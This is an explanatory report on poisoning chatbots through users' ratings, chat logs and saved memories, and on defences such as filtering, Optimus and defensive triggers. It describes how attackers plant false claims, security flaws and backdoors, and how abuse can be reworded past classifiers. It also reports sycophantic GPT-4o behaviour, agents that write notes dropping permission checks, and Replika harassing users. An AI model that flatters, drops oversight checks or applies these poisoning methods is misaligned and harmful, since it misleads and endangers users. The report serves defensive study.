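A rating affects a model differently from a message that it learns to imitate. The user does not write the response, but helps to decide whether the model's own response becomes more or less likely. One training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), works directly with thumbs up and thumbs down. For a context *c*, a response *r* and a rating *f*, which is 1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down, the loss is:

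$$1 - \sigma\left(f\beta\left[\log\frac{M(r \mid c)}{M_0(r \mid c)} - z\right]\right)$$

Here *M* is the model in training and $M_0$ is a copy from before training. The logarithm measures how much more likely the response has become. Subtracting *z* removes the model's overall drift from $M_0$, β sets how strongly the loss reacts, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose β is 1 and *z* is 0. At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is 0.5. Doubling the probability of a response with a thumbs up lowers the loss to 0.33, while doubling the probability of one with a thumbs down raises it to 0.67. Training reduces the loss, so it makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. Because the model uses the same weights for every conversation, its answers to similar questions from other people may also change.

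Large companies combine ratings with other signals. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company describes giving a model a prompt, scoring its responses on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and then making the higher-scoring responses more likely. The weight of each signal matters. Suppose someone wants to quit their job to sell candles, and the model writes a frank reply and a flattering one, with these invented scores:

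| Reply | Quality score | User-approval score | Total with 20% weight on approval | Total with 50% weight on approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

With the higher weight on approval, training favours flattery, even though nobody has changed their opinion of either reply.

### An experiment with 200 dishonest ratings

In *LLM Hypnosis*, researchers mostly at MIT tested whether one user could change what a model tells everyone. The simulated attacker asked the model to choose at random between an accurate statement and a false one, then approved of the false one and disapproved of the accurate one. The randomness mattered because the attacker could reward the false statement only when the model produced it, and the reward would have changed little if the model already produced it every time.

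The main tests used KTO to train Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 rated responses. The attacker supplied 200 of these, and the rest came from an existing collection of ordinary feedback. The researchers then asked the trained model about the same subjects without the attacker's instructions.

One false claim was that an invented animal, the "wag", existed. On two-option questions, the model chose the false answer 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the attacker's prompt. For plausible but false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so an operator relying on such a test would not have noticed the attack.

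However, even 2,000 dishonest ratings among 5,000 had no visible effect on the model's answers to open questions about the invented animal or the news. With 5,000 dishonest ratings among 10,000, false claims appeared in 16% of answers. People usually ask assistants open questions, so the multiple-choice results overstate the effect most users would see.

Computer code was the exception. After only 200 dishonest ratings, the model included a known security flaw in 60% of its open-ended solutions. The researchers suspect that it is easier to shift a model toward something it can already do than to make it assert something new. Most language models can already write insults, so abuse might resemble the code flaw in this respect. But safety training discourages insults much more directly than it discourages one careless line of code. The researchers did not test toxicity, so these figures cannot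 be used to estimate how easily dishonest ratings would produce abuse.

The number of dishonest ratings seemed to matter more than their share. With 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. The researchers think ordinary feedback did little to counteract the attack because it concerned other subjects. Honest ratings might offer just as little protection against abuse at first, because a polite assistant rarely produces insults for people to give a thumbs down.

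A second training method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), uses pairs of responses in which one is preferred. *LLM Hypnosis* calls its effects comparable to those of KTO, but they look much weaker, at 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open ones. It is unclear whether the 11% is the rate or the increase, but either would be far below the result with KTO.

The researchers also tried the attacker's prompt on GPT-5, which produced the false statement 43% of the time. They could not train GPT-5 on the resulting ratings, so this shows only that a much stronger model would produce responses an attacker could reward.

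### When ordinary ratings helped to change ChatGPT

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. By OpenAI's account, it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Even without insults, such encouragement could harm a person in a mental health crisis, much as the replies that ignored distress in the later Virginia Tech experiment could.

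The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought users' ratings had probably made the shift worse, since people sometimes prefer an agreeable reply. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, adds that the company already used such ratings to teach its models and had focused too much on short-term feedback.

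This is good evidence that users' ratings can affect how a shared model behaves. It is weaker evidence of how large their effect was, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the new signal.

Before OpenAI launched the update, its automated tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to launch. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the preference for agreeable replies that had distorted the training could also have made the update look like an improvement.

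OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to test for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

It would be harder for an attacker to make the model abusive through ratings than it was for these users to make it flattering. Many people like flattery, so their ratings pushed the model in the same direction without any coordination. But few people like being insulted by a chatbot, so their ratings would work against the attacker once the model began to insult them.

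### Notes saved from earlier conversations

Some assistants save notes from one conversation and use them in later ones. Microsoft's Copilot saves details such as a user's name and interests by default where the feature is available. Users can edit or delete these memories. Opting out of training does not turn off the memory feature, because memories are added to the model's context and don't change its weights.

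Agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email and web browsers, may keep much more. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, stores its long-term memory, instructions and habits of tool use in text files that it can update. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether everyday conversations could corrupt these files. "Toxic" here refers to this corruption rather than to abusive language. They were concerned that an agent might turn a one-off permission into a permanent rule. For example, a user tells the agent to send one email without checking, and the agent makes a note never to check emails again.

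The benchmark has 350 settings. In 70 of them, a user and the agent have a 24-turn conversation about everyday tasks with no attacker. The other 280 use these conversations but add one hostile message disguised as something like a tool's output or a web page. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to write the conversations, half in English and half in Chinese.

To measure harm, they examined what the agent had added to each file and scored it from 0 to 3 on three questions. Had it become less likely to ask permission (*A*), readier to use powerful tools (*T*), or more inclined to act unchecked (*U*)? The Harm Score adds up the results for all the changed files:

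$$HS = \sum_i W_i\,\frac{A_i + T_i + U_i}{3}$$

The weight *W* is 3 for the files that most influence later behaviour, 2 for those about the agent's and user's identity, and 1 for short-term notes. If the rule about emails went into long-term memory and scored 3, 1 and 2, it would add 6 points.

| Model | Average score, everyday conversations | Average score, most harmful type of hostile message |
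|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.52 | 4.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.47 | 5.96 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.66 | 7.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.90 | 4.96 |

The small differences do not mean that ordinary chat is generally almost as dangerous as an attack. Each hostile version contained the whole everyday conversation plus one message, so much of its score probably came from the everyday part. The researchers also built the everyday conversations around seven patterns, including one they call "confirmation erosion", so some seem designed to provoke the problem. When they developed 50 conversations from real chats instead, the scores were lower, but all four models still made risky notes.

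The score is also based on what an agent wrote down, not on what it later did. Seven people checked 40 of the edits. The score flagged 87% of the edits that most reviewers considered risky, but also many that they considered minor.

As a defence, Xu and colleagues had other language models inspect each change to the files and undo the risky ones. The strongest version, in which three models voted, cut the average Harm Score to between 0.03 and 0.14 and missed about 5% of risky changes. But it also undid between 49% and 61% of harmless changes, so an agent with this defence would lose much of what its user wanted it to remember. The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful changes, which would help only if the user read the requests carefully.

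Similar errors could lead to toxic replies. For example, if a user asks an assistant to mock their cooking, it might save a note that they enjoy harsh jokes, then joke about their father's death when they mention it months later. Xu and colleagues did not test this kind of harm. OpenAI found that memory worsened the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general.

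A saved memory usually affects only the person whose conversation produced it. If a team shares an agent, one member's conversation can change how it responds to the others, but not how separate copies respond to strangers. Memory is therefore a poor way to attack the public, but a more practical way to harm particular colleagues. The attacker also doesn't have to wait for the model to be retrained.

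### How exposed are the large assistants?

Several things make a repeat of the Virginia Tech attack unlikely at a large company. OpenAI fine-tunes its models on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then trains them further with reward signals. A user who types insults at ChatGPT is therefore probably not writing the responses that it learns to imitate, although the policy on training data does not rule this out. An attacker could also wait months without knowing whether the company had used the poisoned data, since OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly a year and tested each one. Finally, an assistant that insulted people who asked ordinary questions would be much easier to catch in testing than one that flattered them.

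The size of these services may offer little protection, because in both *LLM Hypnosis* and Souly and colleagues' experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. However, both studies used far less training data than a large assistant does.

More data can also reach the models now than a few years ago. Engadget reports that Anthropic did not train on consumers' chats until it changed its terms in 2025. Public posts on X serve as training data and can also influence Grok's replies directly, as they did in July 2025. The sycophancy episode showed that a large company's tests can miss a change in behaviour that nobody thought to test for.

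Studies of poisoned topics suggest that hostility confined to one subject would be harder to notice than general abuse. Nobody appears to have documented such an attack on a large assistant through ratings or chat logs, but outsiders would struggle to recognise one because only the company can compare the assistant's replies with its training data.

Smaller services may be at greater risk. A company that fine-tunes an open model directly on its users' messages, without reviewers or separate reward signals, would recreate much of the Virginia Tech setup. Companion apps would have reason to do this, since the approach suits small talk. People who rely on these apps for company could then receive insults that the model learned from other users.

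## Filtering and repairing poisoned training data

An operator that trains a chatbot on its users' messages can first delete those that a toxicity classifier flags. The Virginia Tech experiment tested this filter, along with a similar check on the chatbot's replies, after an attack on 30% of conversations. Together they cut DD-BART's rate of toxic replies from 21.98% to 0.00% on clean queries and from 60.52% to 5.42% on toxic ones. However, the classifier had been trained on abuse much like the attacker's. Cheruvu and colleagues later designed a defence, Optimus, for abuse that classifiers often miss. It replaces suspicious responses with harmless ones and then trains the chatbot to prefer the replacements.

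### Three ways to use a toxicity classifier

Weeks and colleagues tested three existing defences designed for chatbots that pick up toxicity without an attacker. In the simplest, the operator classifies every context-response pair and deletes the toxic ones before training.

Another defence adds a filter on the finished chatbot's replies. The chatbot writes 20 candidate replies to each query, and the system discards those that the classifier flags. If the classifier flags all 20, the system sends the one with the lowest toxicity score.

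ATCON (attribute conditioning) keeps all the training data. The operator puts a label in front of each context that marks the response as toxic or clean, and the model learns to write either kind of response depending on the label. Once the chatbot is in use, the software puts the "clean" label in front of every context.

The table gives the response toxicity rates after the most effective indiscriminate attack, with 30% of conversations poisoned.

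| Defence | DD-BART, clean queries | BlenderBot, clean queries | DD-BART, toxic queries | BlenderBot, toxic queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.98% | 7.60% | 60.52% | 40.06% |
| Training filter, researchers' classifier | 0.00% | 0.00% | 5.86% | 2.22% |
| Training filter, Perspective | 0.04% | 1.42% | 10.86% | 10.80% |
| Training and reply filters | 0.00% | 0.12% | 5.42% | 1.02% |
| ATCON | 0.08% | 0.00% | 6.62% | 2.06% |

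The reply filter added surprisingly little. The researchers describe using the same classifier to filter replies and to count toxic ones, so a reply could count as toxic only if the classifier had flagged all 20 candidates. DD-BART evidently generated almost nothing but toxic replies to some toxic queries. Sending a fixed polite sentence whenever all 20 were flagged would have reduced the measured toxicity rate to zero.

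Using the same classifier to filter the training data and to count the chatbot's toxic responses may make the results look better than they are. Any abuse the classifier misses stays in the training data, and if the chatbot learns it, the classifier misses it again in the count. The researchers also used this classifier to select the attacker's insults, which helps explain why it caught 96.67% of them in DD-BART's data.

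Filtering with Google's Perspective service, a more independent test, left about twice as many toxic replies to toxic queries in DD-BART and five times as many in BlenderBot. Even this result depended on choosing a good threshold. Perspective scores each text from 0 to 1, and at the recommended threshold of 0.9 it caught only 17.3% of the poison. Weeks and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.5, but an operator who didn't know what the attacker had written would have had no such basis for choosing it.

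ATCON has a different weakness, which the experiment did not test, because the model still learns the abuse and only associates it with the "toxic" label. The abuse might return if a faulty update stopped the software from adding the "clean" label, much as old code changed Grok's instructions in 2025.

### Why backdoors were easier to remove

The same defences almost eliminated the backdoors. With the training filter, DD-BART's rate of toxic replies to queries containing the trigger fell from 89.62% to 0.02%. BlenderBot's fell from 99.50% to 0.02% in the version of the attack with repetitive insults. Perspective reduced these rates to 0.72% and 0.04%, respectively.

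Weeks and colleagues explain that to stop a backdoor attack, a filter only has to remove enough insults to break the association between the trigger and abuse. But in an indiscriminate attack, even a small share of insults left in the data keeps the chatbot somewhat toxic.

The results without a defense support this explanation. A classifier that catches 96.67% of the insults misses one in 30, so filtering an attack on 30% of conversations leaves about as many insults as an unfiltered attack on 1%. At 1%, the backdoor barely worked in DD-BART, with toxic replies to 0.10% of queries with the trigger. The indiscriminate attack at 1% still produced toxic replies to 9.58% of toxic queries, not far from the 5.86% that remained after filtering.

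The difference is partly because the researchers tested the trigger only in clean queries, where the indiscriminate attack also had almost no effect after filtering. A fairer comparison would have put the trigger into toxic queries as well.

The result may also depend on the size of the service. In this experiment the filter would have left roughly 240 insults linked to the trigger among 60,000 training pairs. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for other backdoors, the same filter might fail on a service ten times as large, where it would leave about 2,400 insults.

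### Abuse that the classifier has not learned to recognise

Toxic text reworded to escape classifiers weakened all these defences, and DD-BART then gave toxic replies at these rates:

| Defence | Clean queries | Toxic queries | Queries with the backdoor trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training filter, researchers' classifier | 8.00% | 36.72% | 46.56% |
| Training filter, Perspective | 6.04% | 31.00% | 38.70% |
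| Training and reply filters | 1.70% | 18.24% | 13.38% |
| ATCON | 7.26% | 33.52% | 47.46% |

An attacker may not need to disguise abuse, because a filter can miss kinds of abuse that were not in its training examples. When Weeks and colleagues trained a filter only on insults, its recall fell from 96.67% to 70.05% on DD-BART's data and from 95.76% to 59.76% on BlenderBot's.

The researchers did not retrain the chatbots on the data this narrower filter let through, but the results without a defense give an idea of the damage. If the filter misses 30% of the poison in an attack on 30% of conversations, about as much remains as in an unfiltered attack on 9% of conversations. After an unfiltered attack on 10%, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 3.42% of clean queries and 37.80% of toxic ones.

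The operator has to choose the filter's training examples before it knows whether the attacker will use insults, threats or sexual harassment. If the test examples come from the same collection, the filter can score well on them and still fail against a kind of abuse that the collection lacks.

Large companies' classifiers also miss a lot of harmful text. Cheruvu and colleagues tested two of them on 12,000 openly offensive context-response pairs. OpenAI's moderation service caught 55% and Perspective caught 52%. Their weaknesses differed on the specialised pairs, which are harmful only in context. OpenAI's service caught 84% of the biased opinions and Perspective 51%, but Perspective caught 84% of the responses that agreed with toxic statements and OpenAI's service 70%. Using both would catch more of these pairs, though both usually missed responses that ignored signs of distress.

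### How Optimus repairs the data

Optimus works in four steps:

1. A safety-trained model reads each context-response pair as a conversation. The system asks it whether it would be safe to write the next turn and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If "no" is at least as likely as "yes", the system flags the pair.
2. The system keeps the context of each flagged pair but replaces the response with a harmless one.
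3. The operator fine-tunes the chatbot on the repaired dataset.
4. The operator trains it again on the flagged pairs, this time showing it both the original response and the replacement, so that it learns to prefer the replacement.

The classifier in step 1 needs no labelled examples of abuse because it relies on the model's existing tendency to refuse when a conversation becomes harmful. Cheruvu and colleagues used versions of LLaMA-2-Chat and averaged the answers over ten wordings of the question. The best versions caught 86% of the offensive pairs and 83% of the specialised ones. Larger models were not better. The version with 70 billion weights caught only about 70%, and its results varied much more with the wording.

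The replacement in step 2 can be canned or contextual. In the canned reply, the chatbot apologises, admits it doesn't know what to say and thanks the user for sharing. LLaMA-2-Chat writes the contextual reply, an empathetic answer to the user's specific message. For example, if someone writes that all their neighbours are thieves, it might ask what happened and suggest not judging everyone by one bad experience.

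Step 4 uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method for learning from pairs of responses that *LLM Hypnosis* also tested. Training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(c,\,r^+,\,r^-)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{M(r^+ \mid c)}{M_0(r^+ \mid c)} - \beta \log\frac{M(r^- \mid c)}{M_0(r^- \mid c)}\right)\right]$$

- *c* is the context, $r^+$ is the harmless replacement and $r^-$ is the response that the classifier flagged.
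- *M* is the chatbot in training, and $M_0$ is a fixed copy of it from the end of step 3.
- The fraction with $r^+$ shows how much more likely the replacement has become since then, and the fraction with $r^-$ shows the same for the flagged response.
- β sets how strongly the result depends on these changes. A smaller β lets the chatbot move further from the fixed copy.
- σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the flagged pairs.

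At the start, the chatbot and the copy are identical, so both fractions equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and each pair contributes log 0.5, or about −0.69. Suppose β is 0.3. If training makes the replacement twice as likely and the flagged response half as likely, the pair contributes about −0.51. If the flagged response instead becomes a hundredth as likely, the contribution rises to about −0.19. Training can therefore increase the contribution both by teaching the chatbot the harmless response and by making it unlearn the toxic one, whereas ordinary fine-tuning only does the former.

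### What each step contributed

The table shows the results for LLaMA-2-Chat on toxic contexts, using contextual replacements. Without an attack, its rate was 8.8% on the offensive test and 13.1% on the specialised one. After an attack with no defence, the rates rose to 50.8% and 59.6%.

| Test and classifier | Filter only | Replacement | Replacement and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive, LLaMA-2-Chat | 28.2% | 7.1% | 1.2% |
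| Offensive, OpenAI | 38.0% | 27.5% | 15.4% |
| Offensive, Perspective | 29.0% | 14.9% | 6.2% |
| Specialised, LLaMA-2-Chat | 44.1% | 7.6% | 3.2% |
| Specialised, OpenAI | 53.0% | 19.5% | 9.7% |
| Specialised, Perspective | 51.7% | 16.9% | 7.7% |

Replacing toxic responses worked much better than deleting them, probably because the clean data was small talk, with few examples of how to respond to a provocation. Deleting the flagged pairs left about 1,700 offensive pairs that the LLaMA-2-Chat classifier had missed, and these were nearly the only such examples. Replacing the flagged responses gave the chatbot about six harmless examples for every toxic one. For BART and BlenderBot, replacement alone brought every rate below that of an unattacked chatbot.

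The replacements were also essential to the last step. When Cheruvu and colleagues used DPO without first adding them to the fine-tuning data, the rate on the specialised test was 30.87% instead of 3.2%.

Canned replacements usually reduced toxicity more than contextual ones. With the LLaMA-2-Chat classifier and DPO, they lowered the toxicity rate on the offensive test to 0.2%. A single repeated sentence is easy to learn, which is also why repetitive insults made better backdoors. But contextual replacements usually produced more coherent conversations. A stock apology is a poor response to someone who has just mentioned self-harm, even if a classifier labels it harmless.

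The repair made the chatbot somewhat less fluent. On the offensive dataset, its perplexity on ordinary human replies was 4.27 without an attack, 5.31 after an undefended attack and 6.22 after the full repair. This means the average probability it gave each token fell from about 23% to 19% and then 16%. A separate coherence score did not fall, so users might not notice the difference.

Lowering β from 0.3 to 0.1 reduced toxicity on one specialised test from 10.9% to 7.5% but raised perplexity from 5.86 to 6.05. The main experiment had reached 7.7% toxicity with β at 0.3 and the same classifier, so differences of a few points may only reflect variation between runs.

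Optimus also takes longer than ordinary fine-tuning. For 22,000 specialised training pairs, classification, replacement and training together took about 4.1 hours on two high-end graphics processors, compared with 1.2 hours.

### How well Optimus copes with a poor classifier

Cheruvu and colleagues claim that Optimus still works when the classifier misses up to 85% of one kind of toxicity. To test this, they lowered the classifier's recall for one kind of specialised pair at a time. The table gives the overall toxicity rate, which was 13.1% without an attack.

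| Recall for the affected kind | Biased opinions | Agreement with toxic statements | Ignoring distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 13.6% | 46.0% | 9.8% |
| 25% | 13.9% | 37.6% | 8.3% |
| 35% | 12.9% | 28.7% | 9.6% |
| 45% | 10.4% | 28.3% | 8.2% |

The claim holds for biased opinions and ignored distress, but not for agreement with toxic statements, the most common kind of toxicity. When the classifier missed most of this agreement, it missed most of the poison, and the repair removed only part of the damage. Optimus can therefore generalise from the toxicity it catches to a smaller amount that it misses, but an attacker who concentrated on the classifier's main weakness could still do damage.

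Attackers can also target the replacement text. In one test, an attacker made the model that writes contextual replacements produce toxic ones about a tenth of the time. The chatbot's final toxicity rate was 17.3% with Optimus, compared with 50.06% without it, but still higher than that of an unattacked chatbot.

The researchers compared Optimus with StarDSS, a defence from *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025). StarDSS uses a guardrail model to score the safety of each part of a response. Training then reinforces the safe parts and suppresses the unsafe ones. This should help when a response starts politely and ends with an insult, because the chatbot can still learn from the polite beginning.

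On the specialised test, the toxicity rate with StarDSS was 54.3%, hardly better than with no defence. Cheruvu and colleagues blame the guardrail model, which was poor at recognising this kind of harm. But one of the three StarDSS runs failed outright, and even a successful one had a perplexity of about 229, compared with about 6 for Optimus. A chatbot with such high perplexity is barely usable, so the comparison is weak evidence of how StarDSS performs when it works properly. The researchers used the recommended settings for StarDSS, which may not have suited this dataset. It would have been fairer to tune both defences and use the same classifier for each.

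Optimus also did well in dialogue-based learning, when Cheruvu and colleagues tried it in their repeat of the disguised attacks on DD-BART.

| Defence | Trigger queries | Clean queries, indiscriminate attack | Toxic queries, indiscriminate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.18% | 13.76% | 54.78% |
| Training and reply filters | 15.56% | 1.70% | 18.08% |
| Optimus | 0.04% | 0.02% | 0.64% |

The rate of 0.64% is the same as for DD-BART without any attack. However, the attacker had prepared these messages for a different kind of classifier. In separate tests of attacks aimed at the LLaMA-2-Chat classifier, one attack lowered its recall by 52 percentage points, but Optimus still kept the rate on the specialised test at 7.9%.

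Five of the researchers behind Optimus had also worked on the original attack, so the attack and the defence came largely from the same group. They also chose the datasets and trained the classifiers that counted toxic replies. Adding some of the contextual replacements to the classifiers' training examples was a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but it may also have made the classifiers less likely to flag text in that style. Tests by another group, with human judges for a sample of the replies, would give better evidence. The models are also old. LLaMA-2-Chat, which was both the classifier and the largest chatbot attacked, dates from 2023.

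### When a filter removes harmless speech

A false positive is a harmless text that a classifier flags as toxic. The LLaMA-2-Chat classifiers flagged between 2% and 3% of harmless pairs. Most training data in a real service is harmless, so even a low rate can produce many false positives. If 1% of 60,000 pairs were poisoned, a classifier with 86% recall and a 2% false positive rate would flag about 520 poisoned pairs and 1,190 harmless ones. More than two thirds of the flagged pairs would be harmless.

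The rate could also be much higher for speakers whose harmless messages include swearing, slang or talk of abuse, which cause classifier errors. The harmless pairs in this test were all small talk from PersonaChat and contained little of this language.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews evidence that classifiers treat African American English unfairly. In a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, models trained on popular hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect as offensive. The annotators contributed to this bias, since they flagged fewer tweets when the researchers told them the likely dialect. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a similar bias in classifiers trained on each of five datasets.

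Choosing a different threshold does not solve this. *How AI Fails* (2025) tested a classifier across the whole range of thresholds and found more false positives for African American English than for Standard American English at almost every one. *Toxic Bias* (2023) reports that Perspective also rates German text as more toxic.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, labelled replies that oppose hate as hateful and flagged slurs that members of a group use among themselves. In Jigsaw's own early tests, it gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. Perspective also missed hate speech that readers can recognise only with background knowledge.

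A training filter that makes these mistakes deletes the affected users' messages, so the chatbot learns less about how they talk. Optimus could do more harm, because DPO makes the chatbot less likely to give responses like the flagged ones. If a user describes being harassed with a slur and another user replies sympathetically but quotes it, the chatbot could learn to avoid that sympathetic response. Optimus's classifier also judges the conversation as a whole, so it might flag a calm answer to an insult, which is the kind of example most useful for training a chatbot. The contextual replacement would probably be calm too, which limits the damage, but Cheruvu and colleagues did not measure how Optimus affects particular groups of users.

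An operator could have people review a sample of the flagged messages, or consider each user's record, as Meta did with BlenderBot 3. Either check would help only if it did not share the classifier's bias.

### The end of the Perspective API

Much of this research relied on Perspective, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered for free since 2017. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that the service will remain active until 31 December 2026 and gives lower demand for a standalone service as one reason for closing it. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February 2026 and will not help users move to another tool.

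The closure affects companies as well as researchers. A Jigsaw manager said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 research papers that used or studied Perspective, including 29 that used it to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

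After the shutdown, nobody will be able to repeat the Perspective tests by Weeks and colleagues or Cheruvu and colleagues. Even before then, a repeat could have given different results, because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving each version a number. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. An operator that used Perspective to compare its chatbot's toxicity before and after training could have mistaken a change in Perspective for an improvement in the chatbot.

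Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. These scores will help researchers compare a new classifier with Perspective, but they do not cover replies that a chatbot has yet to write.

Switching to another classifier may also preserve the old errors. Si and colleagues found that Perspective and an open classifier called ToxicBert gave the same label 96.1% of the time, although human judges had rejected nearly half of Perspective's toxic labels. High agreement is easy to reach when most texts are harmless, as they were here, but classifiers trained on similar data can also make the same mistakes.

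### Defences that do not look for toxic text

Weeks and colleagues suggest using a clean chatbot to measure how probable the response in each new training pair is. If a user answers a remark about baking with an insult, the clean chatbot should assign that response a low probability, whatever kind of insult it is, so the operator would not need examples of the attacker's abuse. However, jokes and changes of subject are also improbable, and filtering them out could make a chatbot duller. The researchers did not test this method.

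*Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) also uses an earlier model as a reference. Before fine-tuning, the researchers record how the model refuses harmful requests. During fine-tuning, they check whether those refusals become less likely or start to appear in answers to harmless versions of the same requests. These checks could show that a model is losing its safety training. But a chatbot might keep refusing dangerous requests while insulting users in ordinary conversation, so an operator worried about toxicity would also need to record polite replies to small talk.

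*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes that the defender also poison the data to counter backdoors. The defender doesn't know the attacker's trigger, so they plant several of their own, each linked to a string of meaningless words. The aim is for the model to represent all the triggers similarly, so that removing the known ones also disables the unknown one.

The removal step uses 128 clean examples, few enough for a person to check by hand. For each one the model sees the instruction *c* with its normal answer *r*, and a version $c_d$ that contains a defensive trigger, with its nonsense answer $r_d$. Training minimises this loss:

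$$-\log M(r \mid c) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\frac{M(r \mid c_d)}{M(r_d \mid c_d)}\right)$$

The first part is the ordinary training loss on the normal answer. The second part shrinks as the normal answer becomes more likely relative to the nonsense, even when the trigger is present, and λ sets its weight.

Kim and Lee tested the method on backdoors that made models answer harmless instructions rudely. The attacker wrote complete training examples and poisoned 20% of the data, which is far more control than an ordinary user has. The table shows how often the trigger produced a rude or aggressive answer, as judged by GPT-4o on 218 instructions.

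| Attacker's trigger | Llama 2 (7 billion weights), before | After | Qwen3 (8 billion weights), before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rare string of letters | 83.5% | 0.9% | 48.6% | 0.5% |
| A sentence structure | 96.3% | 0% | 87.6% | 0% |
| An added sentence | 96.3% | 0.5% | 82.1% | 0% |
| A language model's writing style | 83.5% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |

Training on the 128 clean examples alone worked well only against the writing-style trigger. With the other triggers, Llama 2 still gave rude answers at least 80% of the time, so the defensive triggers added protection that the clean examples alone did not provide. The attacker's and defender's triggers also had partly similar effects on the models' activations, far more similar than chance would predict.

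The defence made the models somewhat less capable. Qwen3 followed 90.4% of instructions correctly after clean training, but 76.6% to 81.2% after the attack and defence. Much of this loss came from the attack, since the attacked models scored 78.0% to 84.9% without the defence.

A more serious problem is that the method's success depends on the number of defensive triggers. In a smaller version of Qwen3, four triggers reduced the rate of rude answers to 0.5% or less for every kind of attack, but with six the rate was between 38.5% and 97.2%. Kim and Lee suspect that too many triggers teach the model to give a special response to anything unusual, including the attacker's trigger. They could detect this failure because they knew the attacker's trigger. A real operator would not know it, and so could choose the wrong number of defensive triggers and believe the backdoor was gone.

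Defensive poisoning also has no obvious use against an indiscriminate attack, which has no trigger to disable. Kim and Lee did not test the defense against several attackers using different triggers at once, which could easily happen in a service that learns from the public.

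## What toxic replies do to people

The response toxicity rate counts toxic replies but doesn't measure how they affect the people who receive them. Some of the most detailed evidence of these effects comes from users of Replika, a companion app, who have reported disgust, sleepless nights and panic attacks after its chatbot harassed them. Nobody has shown that an attacker caused the harassment, but the reports are still evidence of how abuse from a chatbot can affect people.

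### The harms that researchers expect

Weeks and colleagues warn that toxic replies can harm ordinary users emotionally. They also warn that an attacker could choose a trigger that makes the chatbot bully people who express certain political beliefs, or use violent language when a conversation touches on gender or a minority group. The researchers are especially concerned about vulnerable people, because some chatbots provide companionship and support in healthcare. An attack can also hurt people who rely on a chatbot by leading the company to withdraw it, as Microsoft did with Tay.

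The Virginia Tech experiments could not test these predictions, because the simulated users were chatbots too. A high rate of toxic replies does not show whether a person would be amused or distressed by an insult from a machine.

The prediction about minorities also assumes that people who write about a group belong to it. Someone who asks a chatbot about lesbians may be a lesbian, a lesbian's mother or a student writing an essay, and an abusive answer would probably affect each of them differently.

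### Harassment in Replika's reviews

Replika's maker, Luka, advertises it as "a companion who cares". In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) looked for complaints of sexual harassment in 154,315 English reviews of the app, posted on the Google Play Store between September 2017 and October 2023. They discarded very short and long reviews and kept 35,105 that a classifier rated as negative. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick out 1,040 possible complaints, and human annotators rejected 240 as false alarms, leaving 800.

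The remaining 800 complaints made up about 2.3% of the negative reviews. In the worst month, December 2022, they reached 2.97% of reviews. (One sentence in the paper dates this peak to December 2023, after the data ended.)

Neither figure measures how many users Replika harassed. Most people never review an app, and the annotators did not search the rest of the 35,105 reviews for complaints that GPT-3.5 Turbo had missed. The researchers also discarded long reviews to save money, and those may have contained the fullest accounts of distress.

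In 22% of the complaints, the chatbot persisted with sexual behaviour, often after the user had objected. Some users had given its messages a thumbs down or told it to stop. One had chosen the "brother" setting so that it wouldn't flirt. In 13% of the complaints, the chatbot sent or requested unwanted photos. Twenty-one reviewers identified themselves as minors, including one in elementary school.

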